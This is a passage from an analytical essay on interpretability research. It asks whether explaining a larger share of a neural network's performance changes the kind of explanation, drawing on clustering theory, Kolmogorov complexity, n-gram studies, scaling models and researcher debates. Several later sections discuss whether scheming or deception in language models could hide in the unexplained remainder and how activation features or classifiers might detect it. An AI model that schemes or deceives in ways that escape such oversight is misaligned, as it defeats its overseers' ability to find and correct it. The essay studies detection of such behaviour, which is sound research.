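One solution is always *a* = 0, where both prototypes sit in the same place. If they drift slightly apart, *a* is small and tanh(2*a*/*T*) is about 2*a*/*T*. When *T* is above 2, this is smaller than *a*, so the next step pulls the prototypes back together. When *T* is below 2, it is larger than *a*, and they move further apart until they settle at a new distance. The variance of these data is 1, so this agrees with Rose's general theorem that a cluster splits when the temperature falls to twice its variance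 along the direction in which it varies most.

The average squared error is 1 − *a*², so the prototypes explain a fraction *a*² of the variance.

| Temperature | Best prototypes | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.99 | ±0.12 | 1.5% |
| 1.9 | ±0.38 | 14% |
| 1.5 | ±0.78 | 60% |
| 1 | ±0.96 | 92% |

The variance explained rises continuously from zero. At *T* = 2, when it has barely begun to rise, the summary goes from one typical value to two. The earlier single value, 0, never occurs in the data, so anyone who had taken it for a typical case would have to revise that belief. Between 14 and 92 percent, the same two prototypes just become more accurate. Somebody who saw only the percentages would have no reason to look for a change near zero.

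More complicated data can split many times. Rose used data from six round clouds of points, and as he lowered the temperature, the number of clusters grew from one to six, then jumped to 19. At six, each cluster was a single cloud with no internal groups and no preferred direction to split along, so the extra clusters did not reflect anything in how he had generated the data.

The same pattern holds in rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies how many bits are needed to describe data to within a given average error. The smallest number of bits, plotted against the error, forms a continuous curve. Rose showed that his method follows this curve, with the temperature fixing the slope at each point. He also showed that the best set of prototypes nearly always consists of separate values, whose number grows through a series of continuous transitions. The exception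 is data that follow a bell curve, for which the best prototypes below the first transition form a continuous range.

The example proves only that a measure can change smoothly while the description changes in kind, because an explanation of a neural network is not a list of prototypes. Feature splitting is a real analogue, in which a larger dictionary has several narrow features in place of one broad one. Data can also lack separate groups for a finer description to reveal, as with the bell curve.

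### Kolmogorov's structure function

Rose's method covers only summaries made of prototypes. In 1974 Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a much more general way to relate the complexity of a description to how well it fits. Vereshchagin and Vitányi worked out its properties in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* (2004).

The data are a string *x* of zeros and ones. For a network, this could be a record of its activations on some body of text. A model of the data is any finite set *S* of strings that includes *x*. Its complexity *K*(*S*) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that lists the members of the set. If the set is large, the model leaves much about *x* open, because it takes log₂|*S*| further bits to pick out *x* from the others. The structure function gives the fewest bits that any model can leave open if its complexity is at most α:

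*h(α) = minimum of log₂|S|, over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α*

For example, suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times and writes 01 for heads and 10 for tails. The simplest model is "any string of 2,000 bits", which leaves 2,000 bits open. A model that allows only strings made of the pairs 01 and 10 might be a few dozen bits longer, but it leaves only 1,000 bits open. No pattern remains after that. A more complex model can still leave fewer bits open by recording individual flips, but each bit added to the model then saves only one.

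The function therefore drops sharply, then declines steadily by one bit for each extra bit of model complexity. Vereshchagin and Vitányi treat the simplest model on that steady stretch as containing all the meaningful information in the data. Simpler models miss some of it, and more complex ones add only noise.

They also connect *h* to prediction. A program can read *x* one bit at a time, assigning a probability *p* to each bit before reading it. Its loss is the sum of −log₂ *p*, which is also how a language model's loss is calculated, apart from the units. The lowest loss that a program of complexity α can achieve is almost the same function as *h*. Any curve on which each extra bit of complexity lowers the loss by at least one bit is, to within a small error, the curve for some string. The loss can fall evenly, in several steps, or in one sharp drop after a long stretch of little progress,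 and a tiny increase in complexity can turn a poor fit into a perfect one. This result therefore doesn't settle the debate about neural networks, since each side could be right about some network.

Nobody can settle the matter by computing the function for a real model. Being sure that no program of up to α bits gives a smaller set would require knowing what all of them eventually produce, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever finish. One can run the programs side by side and keep the smallest set found so far. The resulting estimate eventually reaches the true value, but one cannot know when it has. The search is also hopeless in practice, since there are more than 10³⁰ strings of just 100 bits to try as programs. Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe their results as "pristine truths that hold in a platonic world" and offer them as a guide for work with more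 ordinary models.

Interpretability researchers therefore see only the best explanations anyone has found. If progress on a network stalls and then leaps ahead, there may have been no good explanation of intermediate length, or everyone may have missed one.

### Whether more detail makes a better explanation

Philosophers of science have a similar debate about mechanisms in biology. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver (2006) distinguishes several kinds of model that can be useful without explaining. Some only summarise data. Some sketch a mechanism but leave out crucial details or replace them with filler terms, which name a job without describing how it is done. Others describe how a mechanism might work, whether or not it works that way. His main example is Hodgkin and Huxley's mathematical model of the electrical impulse in a nerve cell, which researchers later developed into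 a fuller explanation.

Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, place the change in kind very early, at the step from models that describe only a system's inputs and outputs to models that reveal at least some of the mechanism inside. They deny both that a model must include every detail to be explanatory and that it explains more the more details it has.

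Whether a model explains something or only describes it depends on the question. Siegel and Craver use the example of the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law helps explain why a balloon popped when somebody heated it with a hair dryer, but it cannot explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact more precisely. Similarly, a short program for an induction head helps explain why a language model predicted "Quill", since the head is one part of that model. But the program doesn't explain how the head itself works, because it only describes the head's inputs and outputs.

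The step from a sketch to a complete description is harder to classify. Replacing a filler term with details looks like a difference of degree, but it can lead to a revision if no single part does the job the term named. Completeness is also separate from correctness, since a detailed account of how a mechanism might work can be entirely wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* records Craver's denial that he thinks more detail is always better, a view critics have attributed to him. He accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have good practical reasons to leave things out. The philosopher Arnon Levy objected in 2014 that this position still undervalues models that are deliberately sketchy. In a passage quoted in Kohar's *mechanistic explanatory texts*, Levy argues that calling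 the Hodgkin-Huxley model a sketch cannot account for what scientists gain by ignoring structural detail.

Craver and David Kaplan replied in 2020 that adding detail improves an explanation only if the detail is relevant, and that relevance depends on a contrast. In the definition Kohar cites, the complete mechanism for one outcome as opposed to another consists of all and only the factors relevant to that difference. If one asks why a model predicted "Quill" and not "Brook", the relevant factors include the earlier appearance of "Tessa Quill" and the head that matched it. If one asks why it predicted "Quill" and not "the", whatever made a surname likely is also relevant. Adding this to the answer about "Brook" would make that answer longer but no better. An explanation can therefore be complete for one contrast even if it recovers only half of a head's effect on the loss.

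On this definition, an explanation that includes nine of ten relevant factors is one factor short of complete. But only someone who has all ten, and knows there are no more, can conclude that nothing else made a difference.

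## The argument that the unexplained remainder differs in kind

A researcher who has found nine of ten relevant factors might expect the tenth to resemble them. The case against expecting this in large language models draws heavily on the 2023 dialogue between Greenblatt and colleagues, and it has four premises:

1. Common, simple regularities account for most of a model's improvement in loss over a crude baseline.
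2. Explanations capture those regularities first.
3. What separates strong models from weak ones lies in the last few percent.
4. The mechanisms people most want to find lie there too.

If all four premises are true, someone could explain 95 percent of a model's performance and still know little about what makes it capable or dangerous. Some have much better evidence than others, and nobody designed the experiments below to test whether explaining more of a network changes the kind of explanation one gets.

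### How much word counts can predict

An n-gram rule predicts the next token from how often each token followed the preceding few tokens in the training data. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) measured how often such rules match a transformer's predictions. He trained a model with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4.

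His rules look at up to seven preceding tokens. A rule can keep a token, ignore it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches anything. For example, one story has a sentence that begins "Roxy loved to". The rule that fits best keeps "loved to" and the full stop before the sentence, but replaces "Roxy" with a wildcard. It then counts which tokens followed matching passages in the training stories. The most common is "play", which is also the transformer's top prediction, although the story continues with "climb".

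For each prediction, Nguyen picked whichever of 378 rules gave probabilities closest to the transformer's. On about 22,000 tokens from 100 new stories, the chosen rule's top prediction matched the transformer's 78 percent of the time. The transformer predicted the actual next token 69.6 percent of the time. When the rules could use only one preceding token, agreement fell to 30 percent. Measuring closeness differently raised the best result to 79 percent, and the corresponding figure for a model trained on Wikipedia was 68 percent.

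These figures are generous because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the prediction it had to match. With 378 rules available, some will match by luck. He also tried a single fixed rule, which finds the longest run of up to seven preceding tokens that occurs in the training data and counts what followed it. This rule matched the transformer 56.7 percent of the time. He calls his rules descriptions rather than explanations because they don't predict which rule will fit next. Agreement on the top token also doesn't measure a share of the loss, because two predictors can favour the same token with very different confidence.

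A match with n-gram statistics also does not show that the transformer works by counting. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) points out that a transformer could represent these statistics without relying on them. In its experiments, transformers did worse than simple counting methods at learning n-gram models with arbitrary probabilities.

More recently, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, used one fixed formula for all of a model's predictions. They took about 78,000 words in sentences that none of their models had seen in training, and tried to predict the log probability that a model gave each word, which is its loss on that word with the sign reversed. The formula used only how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how close its meaning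 is to the rest of the context. They fitted it separately to over 1,400 checkpoints of models with up to 12 billion parameters.

The formula fit best early in training, when it explained between 86 and 98 percent of the variance, depending on the model. The share it explained then fell, though never below half in any model. It fell furthest in the largest Pythia models, as they were pulling ahead of the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues infer that the larger models had begun to use more complex cues.

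Simple regularities account for much of what language models predict, but the share falls as models become more capable. The largest model in the study is small by current standards, so the share could be even lower in today's strongest models.

### What models learn first

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested whether networks learn simple statistics before complicated ones. They trained image classifiers on ordinary pictures in ten classes and regularly tested them on altered ones. In one test, they took pictures from one class, such as aeroplanes, and adjusted the pixels until their averages and pairwise correlations matched those of a second class, such as birds. Early in training, the networks often put these pictures in the second class. One type of network did so over 40 percent of the time after about 1,000 training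 steps, compared with 10 percent by chance. By the end of training, the networks were much less sensitive to these statistics.

For language, they used Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They generated nonsense text that preserved only the frequency of either each token or each pair of neighbouring tokens, and measured the models' loss on it throughout training. The lowest possible loss was 2.89 bits per byte on the first type of text and 2.04 on the second. The models' loss on both types reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for the first type. It then rose until about step 1,000, presumably because their predictions had started to rely on structure that the nonsense lacked.

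After that, the loss fell again, most clearly in the larger models. Belrose and colleagues think the models had learned to infer the odd statistics from the text they were given. In the largest model, the loss was level across each passage early in training, but later in training it fell as the passage went on. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

Michaelov and colleagues found the same order in two other network designs, Mamba and RWKV. As a model's predictions become more like the statistics of longer word sequences, they also become less like those of shorter ones. Nguyen's transformer also moved away from rules with short contexts. These models were not simply adding new mechanisms on top of word counts. If a more general mechanism has replaced the counts, a simple rule may still reproduce many of the finished model's predictions, but it would describe a mechanism the model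 no longer uses.

### What researchers explain first

The order in which researchers explain a trained network may differ from the order in which it learned. Michaelov and colleagues cite evidence that models develop induction heads only after learning word-sequence statistics from the training data. Yet induction heads were among the first mechanisms researchers described in language models. Researchers look for things they can recognise and test, which are not always what the network learned first or uses most.

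There is still some reason to expect a connection. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports experiments on networks trained to compute several features of the same input. How strongly a network represented a feature depended partly on how complex and common the feature was, and on when the network learned it. Sparse autoencoders add to this bias because they tend to capture features that make the activations vary a lot.

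A later paper, *Representation biases* (2025), warns of a "streetlight effect", in which a whole field studies the features that give strong signals and ignores the rest. The easily found features do affect what the network does, but some important features may be hard to detect unless researchers already know what to look for.

Neuroscientists have had this worry for much longer. In 2005 Bruno Olshausen and David Field argued that most of what V1 does was still unexplained, even though V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, was one of the best-studied parts of the brain. One reason they gave was that the recorded neurons were a biased sample. Electrodes most easily pick up large, active neurons, and experimenters tended to keep the ones that responded to their test images. Many other neurons could fire rarely, or only in response to something more complicated,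 and an account of the recorded neurons would explain little about them.

Work on language models shows signs of a similar bias. Leo Gao's team at OpenAI trains models with very few connections so that their circuits are easier to understand. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he reports that neurons and connections picked at random from these models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits the team isolated.

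This is a good reason not to assume that the unexplained parts resemble the explained ones. But it is weak evidence that they contain new kinds of mechanism, because a part can be hard to interpret when it does something familiar in a messy way. Unlike neuroscientists, interpretability researchers can record every activation in a network, so they could choose components at random and report how many they can explain.

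### The last two percent of GPT-4

In the dialogue, Shlegeris observed that GPT-2 Small gets most of the way to GPT-4's performance if the baseline is a model with its components ablated. An explanation can therefore score very high without covering anything that makes GPT-4 smarter than GPT-2. Nanda asked whether they could instead measure how much of the difference between the two models an explanation accounts for. Shlegeris replied that this only rescales the same measure, and that they would still have to decide how high a score was good enough.

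Greenblatt estimated that an explanation that recovers less than 98 percent of GPT-4's performance on web text leaves a model about as good as GPT-3.5, its predecessor. He measured recovery against a baseline predictor that uses only the frequencies of single tokens or of pairs. He added that he should double-check his numbers, and he described his related threshold of 99 percent for large models as "napkin math". The estimate is rough, since he did not show the calculation, and both models are now several years old.

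The invented model used earlier, which has a loss of 2.0 nats, shows how such an estimate could be right. Suppose a predictor that knows only pair frequencies has a loss of 5.0 nats. An explanation that recovers 98 percent of the difference between the two losses has a loss of 2.06 nats. On the model's scaling curve, training with only 30 percent of the compute would raise the loss by the same 0.06 nats.

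Nanda called Greenblatt's point compelling, but doubted that GPT-4 was slightly better everywhere. He thought much of the difference relevant to safety came from a few crucial places where GPT-4 gets something right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong. If so, researchers could concentrate on those places and might not need to explain 98 percent of everything.

To test this, Shlegeris suggested picking a task at which a large model is far better than a small one, then seeing whether an explanation taken from the large model could raise the small model's performance 80 percent of the way to the large model's. Greenblatt thought this was much harder than anything the field had done. Nanda was more hopeful about multiple-choice questions, where performance jumps between small and large models, but he worried that the relevant factual knowledge would be spread over many MLP layers.

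His other reply was that some of the lost performance may be damage from ablation. Shlegeris asked why anyone should think so when the explanation might be wrong in some important way. Greenblatt was open to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation, which could reduce such damage. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, such retraining recovered up to about half of the lost performance, so some of it was probably damage. Part of the rest may come from the memorised text and noise that Vaintrob would leave unexplained.

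### A model in which the remainder is only rarer

Nanda based his first reply on Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that what a network learns comes in separate units of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A network either has a given skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful skills first. Suppose the fraction of tokens on which the *k*-th most common skill helps is

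*p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))*

Suppose also that each skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it helps, and that no token needs more than one skill. Adding up the tokens whose skills the network has not yet learned gives the loss of a network with *n* skills:

*loss ≈ floor + constant × n^(−α)*

The average loss then falls along a smooth curve, although the network gains each skill all at once.

Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits of a string contained an odd or even number of ones. The networks learned the subtasks abruptly, roughly from most to least common, while the average loss fell smoothly.

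For the Pythia models, they estimated α at 0.083. If their theory is right, this is enough to calculate how much an explanation with a high score could leave out. Suppose a model has a million skills, an explanation covers only the most common ones, and loss recovered is measured against a baseline model with no skills.

| Share of skills explained | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| 1% | 80% |
| 10% | 91% |
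| 50% | 97.4% |
| 76% | 99% |

An explanation that recovers over 97 percent of the loss could leave out half of a model's one million skills. A model with only the other half would be weaker, which supports the premise that the last few percent separate strong models from weak ones. This also fits Olah's comparison between dark matter and features that are too rare for current methods to find.

But this calculation doesn't require the missing skills to be of a new kind. In the artificial problem, the rarest subtask calls for the same type of computation as the most common one. Somebody who had explained the common subtasks and looked only at the loss would underestimate the size of the remainder, but would find no new mechanism in it.

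Real language models fit the theory only in part. As Nanda remembered, larger Pythia models reach near-zero loss on more tokens. However, the loss on most tokens falls gradually over several model sizes rather than suddenly at one. Michaud and colleagues can explain this by supposing that predicting most tokens depends on many skills, but they admit that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

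They also tried to find the skills by taking 10,000 of the smallest model's confident, correct predictions and grouping those that called for similar changes to the model's parameters. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts well how loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

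Michaud and colleagues also allow that scaling might completely change what networks learn instead of adding more skills. The case for expecting a change of content depends on this possibility. Their experiments compared losses and grouped predictions without identifying the mechanisms, so they cannot show whether the skills found only in a larger model work in a new way.

### Where the important mechanisms are

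Greenblatt worried that an explanation of 90 percent of a model's performance would cover only things that never presented a safety concern. Weak models are not very dangerous, and they already have most of a strong model's performance on ordinary text. Whatever makes a strong model dangerous is therefore likely to be among the things it does better than weak models do. Greenblatt allowed that an explanation might include many of GPT-4's distinctive abilities, but he objected that nobody could tell from the score whether it did.

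The elimination works only if danger comes from mechanisms that weak models lack. It could also come from familiar mechanisms in a new combination, and then it would not be in the unexplained remainder. Greenblatt himself thought that unforeseen interactions between parts might amount to scheming even if researchers had turned the whole model into a program and understood every part.

The mechanisms might also be closely related to ones that researchers already study. Nanda expected deception to split into many subtle features that blend into a model's general reasoning about people. Explaining ordinary social reasoning would then reveal part of how a model deceives. Habryka hoped that even a very incomplete account could catch obvious cases of deception, for example if features related to deception activated when someone asked an innocent question. Greenblatt thought a simple classifier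 trained on the activations would catch such cases better.

Greenblatt also considered explaining over 98 percent of only the components that matter for safety, but he doubted that anyone could explain these that precisely without understanding the others. The premise about where the important mechanisms lie has the least direct evidence of the four, because nobody has found a naturally arising mechanism for scheming and measured how much it contributes to the loss.

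### Finding many errors at once

All four premises could be true while every earlier explanation remained correct, so anyone who expects those explanations to be revised needs a separate argument. Leo Gao offers one in his 2025 essay by comparing two ways of finding faults in software. A programmer can add print statements, which display a few values while the program runs. Each run gives her a little information, and the picture she builds from it may be misleading. She can instead use a debugger, which lets her pause the program and inspect its values. Gao writes that she then suddenly notices many incorrect assumptions she didn't know she was making.

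The comparison gives a plausible reason for errors to come to light together. False assumptions can support one another, so each looks reasonable until someone checks the others. But Gao's example contrasts guessing from a program's outward behavior with looking inside it, not a partial account of the inside with a full one. And a debugger is useful because the programmer knows what the variables stand for, whereas interpretability researchers can already read every number in a network but don't know what the numbers mean.

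The essay gives no case in which a nearly complete explanation of a language model overturned many earlier beliefs, and there could hardly be one yet. Gao wants explanations that can replace a model's real activations, and circuits that pass causal scrubbing, without making the model perform worse. He says every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest versions of these tests. His argument for revision therefore rests on the analogy, though it may still be right.

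In a comment on the dialogue between Greenblatt and colleagues, Bushnaq described in more detail how a partial account could be mistaken. He imagined a network that draws whatever animal a user asks for. Its early layers turn the request into fifty numbers for properties such as furriness, size and tail length, and its later layers draw the animal from these numbers alone. A sparse autoencoder trained on the later layers might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a researcher would naturally but wrongly conclude that these layers use the concept of a giraffe.

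An intervention could reveal the mistake. If someone set the fifty numbers to values that describe a unicorn, the network would draw one, even if its training data contained no unicorns. An account based on a list of known animals would not predict this.

Bushnaq's example also shows why explaining a larger share might not lead to the revision. He expected a larger dictionary to add more specific features, such as "fat giraffe". The reconstruction would presumably improve while the researcher's mistake remained. To correct it, she would have to study how the later layers use the activations.

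A commenter called nostalgebraist replied that language models differ from the drawing network because they perform a huge number of tasks, but only about one at a time. A dictionary of limited size cannot give every combination of properties its own entry in every task, so it tends to learn the variables that the model uses. Sam Marks added that he and two colleagues had trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M after replacing its weights with random ones, and most of the resulting features followed no obvious pattern. This suggests that the clearer features in the trained model depend on what the model learned and not only on the text. But a trained network could separate giraffes from elephants in its activations without using either concept to draw them.

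A mathematician who commented on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* raised the possibility that the form of the explanation might change. Researchers might divide all the relevant inputs into small regions and find a correct explanation for each, yet find no single explanation that holds across all of them. Someone who had explained only a few regions could easily miss this, because each explanation would look like a piece of a larger one.

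## The argument that more explanation is only more of the same

Many researchers expect the unexplained part of a network to resemble the part they can already explain. There are four independent reasons to think so. The unexplained part may be a long tail of small heuristics and memorised facts. Apparent jumps may result from the measure used. Mechanisms may come in every size, with no natural break between kinds. And a nearly complete explanation may be too large for anyone to understand.

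### A long tail of heuristics

In the dialogue between Greenblatt and colleagues, Nanda said he expected models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in complicated ways. A heuristic is a narrow rule that usually works, such as predicting a closing quotation mark at the end of a line of speech. If a model consists mostly of such rules and memorised facts, a researcher who has explained the thousand most useful ones would have another thousand left that matter less. Explaining those would make the explanation longer without revealing a new principle.

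Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases where no simple rule gives the right answer. A compressed account keeps the general patterns but loses these edge cases, where the risks often lie. They also quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warns that trying to explain something leads people to look for general patterns and overlook exceptions.

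Few people have directly examined what an explanation leaves out, but Nanda described one attempt, for the GPT-2 Small head that suppresses repeated words. As he remembered it, two researchers removed the cases that fitted their explanation and sampled from the top 5 percent of cases where the head improved the loss. They mostly found variants of the same behaviour, such as a word that splits into different tokens because no space comes before it. This is the most direct evidence for the long tail, but it is weak, because Nanda wasn't sure of the details and the sample left out the many cases where the head helped only slightly.

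A random sample of all the unexplained entries would be a fairer test. If one in a hundred of them worked in some new way, a sample of 300 would miss all of those only about 5 percent of the time. If one in a thousand did, the sample would miss them all about 74 percent of the time, and a million unexplained entries would contain a thousand of them. Sampling can therefore support the claim that most of the unexplained entries are more of the same, but not that all of them are.

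The best reply to the argument is that a list of heuristics may be a different kind of explanation. Suppose an early account describes a model as having a general method for telling which of two numbers is larger, with a few exceptions. A fuller account lists 400 narrow rules, such as "the number with more digits is larger", and no general method. Each rule is unremarkable, but together they replace the general method with a list. The two accounts also predict different results on unusual inputs. A general method should work on two 30-digit numbers that differ only in the middle, but a model that has only the 400 rules will probably fail if none of them covers such a pair. Researchers have reported something similar in how some language models do arithmetic. The reply doesn't apply if the early account was already a list, because adding rules would only make it longer.

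New entries in a list of a model's heuristics can also require changes to old ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2021 study of BERT, an older language model, that found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a particular neuron. On a different dataset, other kinds of sentence activated it most strongly instead. Anyone who had listed the first pattern as one of the model's heuristics would have had to revise that entry.

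Interactions between heuristics are a further difficulty. A thousand heuristics form 499,500 pairs, and if the heuristics in many of those pairs affect each other, a list of what each one does alone leaves out much of the computation. This is true even if the interactions involve no new type of mechanism. Nanda thought such interactions, along with disturbances from ablation and numerical error, made it unrealistic to expect anything close to 99 percent.

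### Jumps that come from the measure

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, which small language models lack and which appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a passage in which they blame "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics" and say that linear or continuous metrics show smooth, predictable progress.

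For example, suppose a test counts a ten-token answer as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

*share of answers fully correct = p¹⁰*

The effect is stronger for longer answers:

| Accuracy per token | Ten-token answers fully correct | Fifty-token answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.00001 |
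| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.36 |

Accuracy per token rises by less than a quarter, but the share of ten-token answers that are correct rises more than sevenfold. The first model would appear to lack the ability altogether if the answers were fifty tokens long.

A pass mark can make a benchmark's result jump even when the underlying score rises smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a score that rises with the logarithm of a model's size. If the benchmark reports only whether that score exceeds a threshold, its result jumps from 0 to 1 at one size.

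The same thing can happen when the model stays fixed and the explained share of it grows. Suppose a researcher replaces part of a model with successively better explanations, and accuracy per token rises steadily from 0.80 to 0.98. If she counts only ten-token answers with every token correct, her success rate rises from 11 to 82 percent. She might conclude that her latest additions contain the mechanism for the task, when they only made each token a little more reliable.

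Errors may also build up across layers. Bushnaq points out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that studying circuits of autoencoder features requires using autoencoders at several layers at once, which could damage performance more than using a single one. In a comment on the dialogue, Greenblatt expected it to be much harder for an explanation to preserve 80 percent of performance on a task, such as solving programming problems, than to recover 80 percent of the loss on web text.

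The comparison with emergent abilities is limited because a jump in the score does not define a change in kind. People test for new content or revision by classifying mechanisms and carrying out interventions. Schaeffer's argument removes a bad reason for believing in a change, but gives no reason to think that none occurred. A smooth score is equally weak evidence against a change, since the variance explained in the clustering example rose smoothly while one prototype split into two.

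Another difference is that researchers choose the order in which they explain a network's parts. Suppose a computation needs four components in a row, and an explanation that gets any of them wrong recovers none of it. The score will jump when a researcher explains the last component, whichever one that is. The jump would appear even on a continuous measure, though the last component may be just like the other three.

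Strict scoring can also be the right choice. Someone who wants to replace a model with a readable program needs complete answers to be correct, so the difference between 11 and 82 percent matters to her even if the underlying change was gradual.

Some jumps in ability still appear when the measure changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested training checkpoints on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. They measured accuracy, the probability each model gave to the correct choice, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the choices. Guessing evenly among four choices gives a Brier score of 0.75. On all three measures, performance began to improve markedly only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain value.

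*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares networks trained on addition from different random starting points and tested on sums of unfamiliar length. It replaces exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer. The networks still fell into distinct clusters, so exact-match scoring alone had not created the division.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) names further tasks that show jumps on continuous measures, including modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet. It also disputes the cutoff Schaeffer and colleagues used to decide which results count as emergent, because scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent from four models of increasing size would have fallen below it.

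These studies all compare different networks or stages of training, so they are only indirect evidence about what happens when somebody explains more of one finished network. They do suggest that sceptics cannot dismiss every jump in advance. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a jump persists with other metrics, subsets of the data and prompts, and whether there is a mechanism behind it. The check for a mechanism is the most relevant to whether a change is one of kind.

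### Mechanisms of every size

Even if new mechanisms keep turning up, they might differ from the old ones mainly in size. The clearest source for this idea is a discussion of how networks learn. In October 2023 a new research organisation, Timaeus, announced that it would study phase transitions, abrupt changes during training in which a network acquires new structure. A commenter worried that a tool for detecting them would go off constantly.

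One of the researchers behind the programme replied that transitions probably come in a range of sizes. Large ones, such as the formation of induction heads, affect how the whole network computes. A small one occurs when a toy network begins to store features in superposition. The researcher expected people to find the large transitions first and to need better tools for the small ones, just as physicists need higher energies to study shorter distances.

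A sceptic can apply this picture to a finished network. If its mechanisms come in every size, explaining more of the network means working down from the largest to the smallest. Each mechanism is only slightly smaller than the one before, so there is no obvious point at which the kind of explanation should change.

However, a continuous range of sizes doesn't imply a single kind. Living things come in nearly every size from whales to bacteria, but organisms without cell nuclei occur only near the small end. The researcher's two examples also differ in kind, since an induction head copies text and superposition is a way of storing features.

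The same researcher admitted that the range could also have a large gap, with "just a desert" beyond the transitions that are easy to see. In that case, all the transitions that matter for alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) might be too small to study without a lot of computing power or very sophisticated ideas.

Such a gap could mislead people about how close they are to finishing. Suppose the mechanisms researchers have found in a model each lower its loss by between 0.001 and 0.1 nats, and the next largest lower it by only 0.00001. Researchers using a tool ten times as sensitive would find nothing new, and they might conclude that they had found every mechanism and attribute the remaining loss to noise. But if the model had 20,000 of the small mechanisms and their effects simply added up, together they would lower the loss by 0.2 nats.

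Nobody knows which view is right. Timaeus said the strongest criticism of its own approach was that phase transitions occur in training but may not be common. A commenter doubted that anyone had shown they occur outside toy networks, because a loss curve can be S-shaped without a phase transition in the physicist's sense.

The reply distinguished two meanings of "transition". In a dynamical transition, the parameters stay near one configuration for a while during training and then move towards another, which in clear cases produces two plateaus in the loss. In a Bayesian transition, the most plausible parameters given the data shift suddenly from one region to another once the number of examples passes a critical value. In 2023 nobody had shown Bayesian transitions in larger networks, though the researcher was reasonably confident they existed.

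*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) has since reported abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary, and interprets them as a real reorganisation. These results make a scoring artefact less likely, but they don't show how the sizes of a network's mechanisms are distributed. A survey of sizes would probably have to look beyond performance. Murfet, the mathematician whose research agenda Timaeus follows, has noted that training and test performance tend to show a transition late.

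### When the explanation is as large as the network

Hendrycks and Hiscott's other objection is that a model is far longer than an explanation a person can hold in mind. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up less than a kilobyte, or around a paragraph. That makes the weights at least a billion times as long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they reason, developers could probably have made the model far smaller.

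Every network already has a perfect explanation, which is a record of every step it takes on a given input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation. The record proves that the network produces its output, but it is neither concise nor illuminating. For GPT-2 Small, it would include roughly a hundred million multiplications for a single token. As an explanation covers more of a network, it might approach this record, and nobody would be able to follow it long before it got there.

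The leading comment on Gao's essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, argues that a researcher can't be certain of her answer to a question if she considers only the details that bear on it. She must also show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer, and for that she needs the rest of the details. The comment therefore rejects the obvious reply that nobody needs to hold the whole explanation in mind at once.

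She could settle for an answer that is very reliable but not certain. The commenter was once more optimistic, but now thinks this is hard in practice because networks can compensate when someone disables a part, and some heads suppress the answer that others promote. The commenter also sees little reason to call such a modest goal ambitious.

But a long explanation may be well or badly organised. A telephone directory may have a million entries, and anyone who knows the alphabet can use it. If a name is missing from its proper place, the reader knows it isn't in the directory at all. If the same entries were shuffled, she would have to read every page to be sure. A long explanation of a network would be useful if it had some equivalent of alphabetical order, so that people knew where anything relevant to their question must be.

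The size argument also fits poorly with the claim that nothing changes in kind. If people can follow an explanation when it covers 80 percent of a network but not when it covers 99 percent, they can no longer use it as they did. That is a good reason to doubt that completeness brings insight, but it is also a change in what the explanation can be used for.

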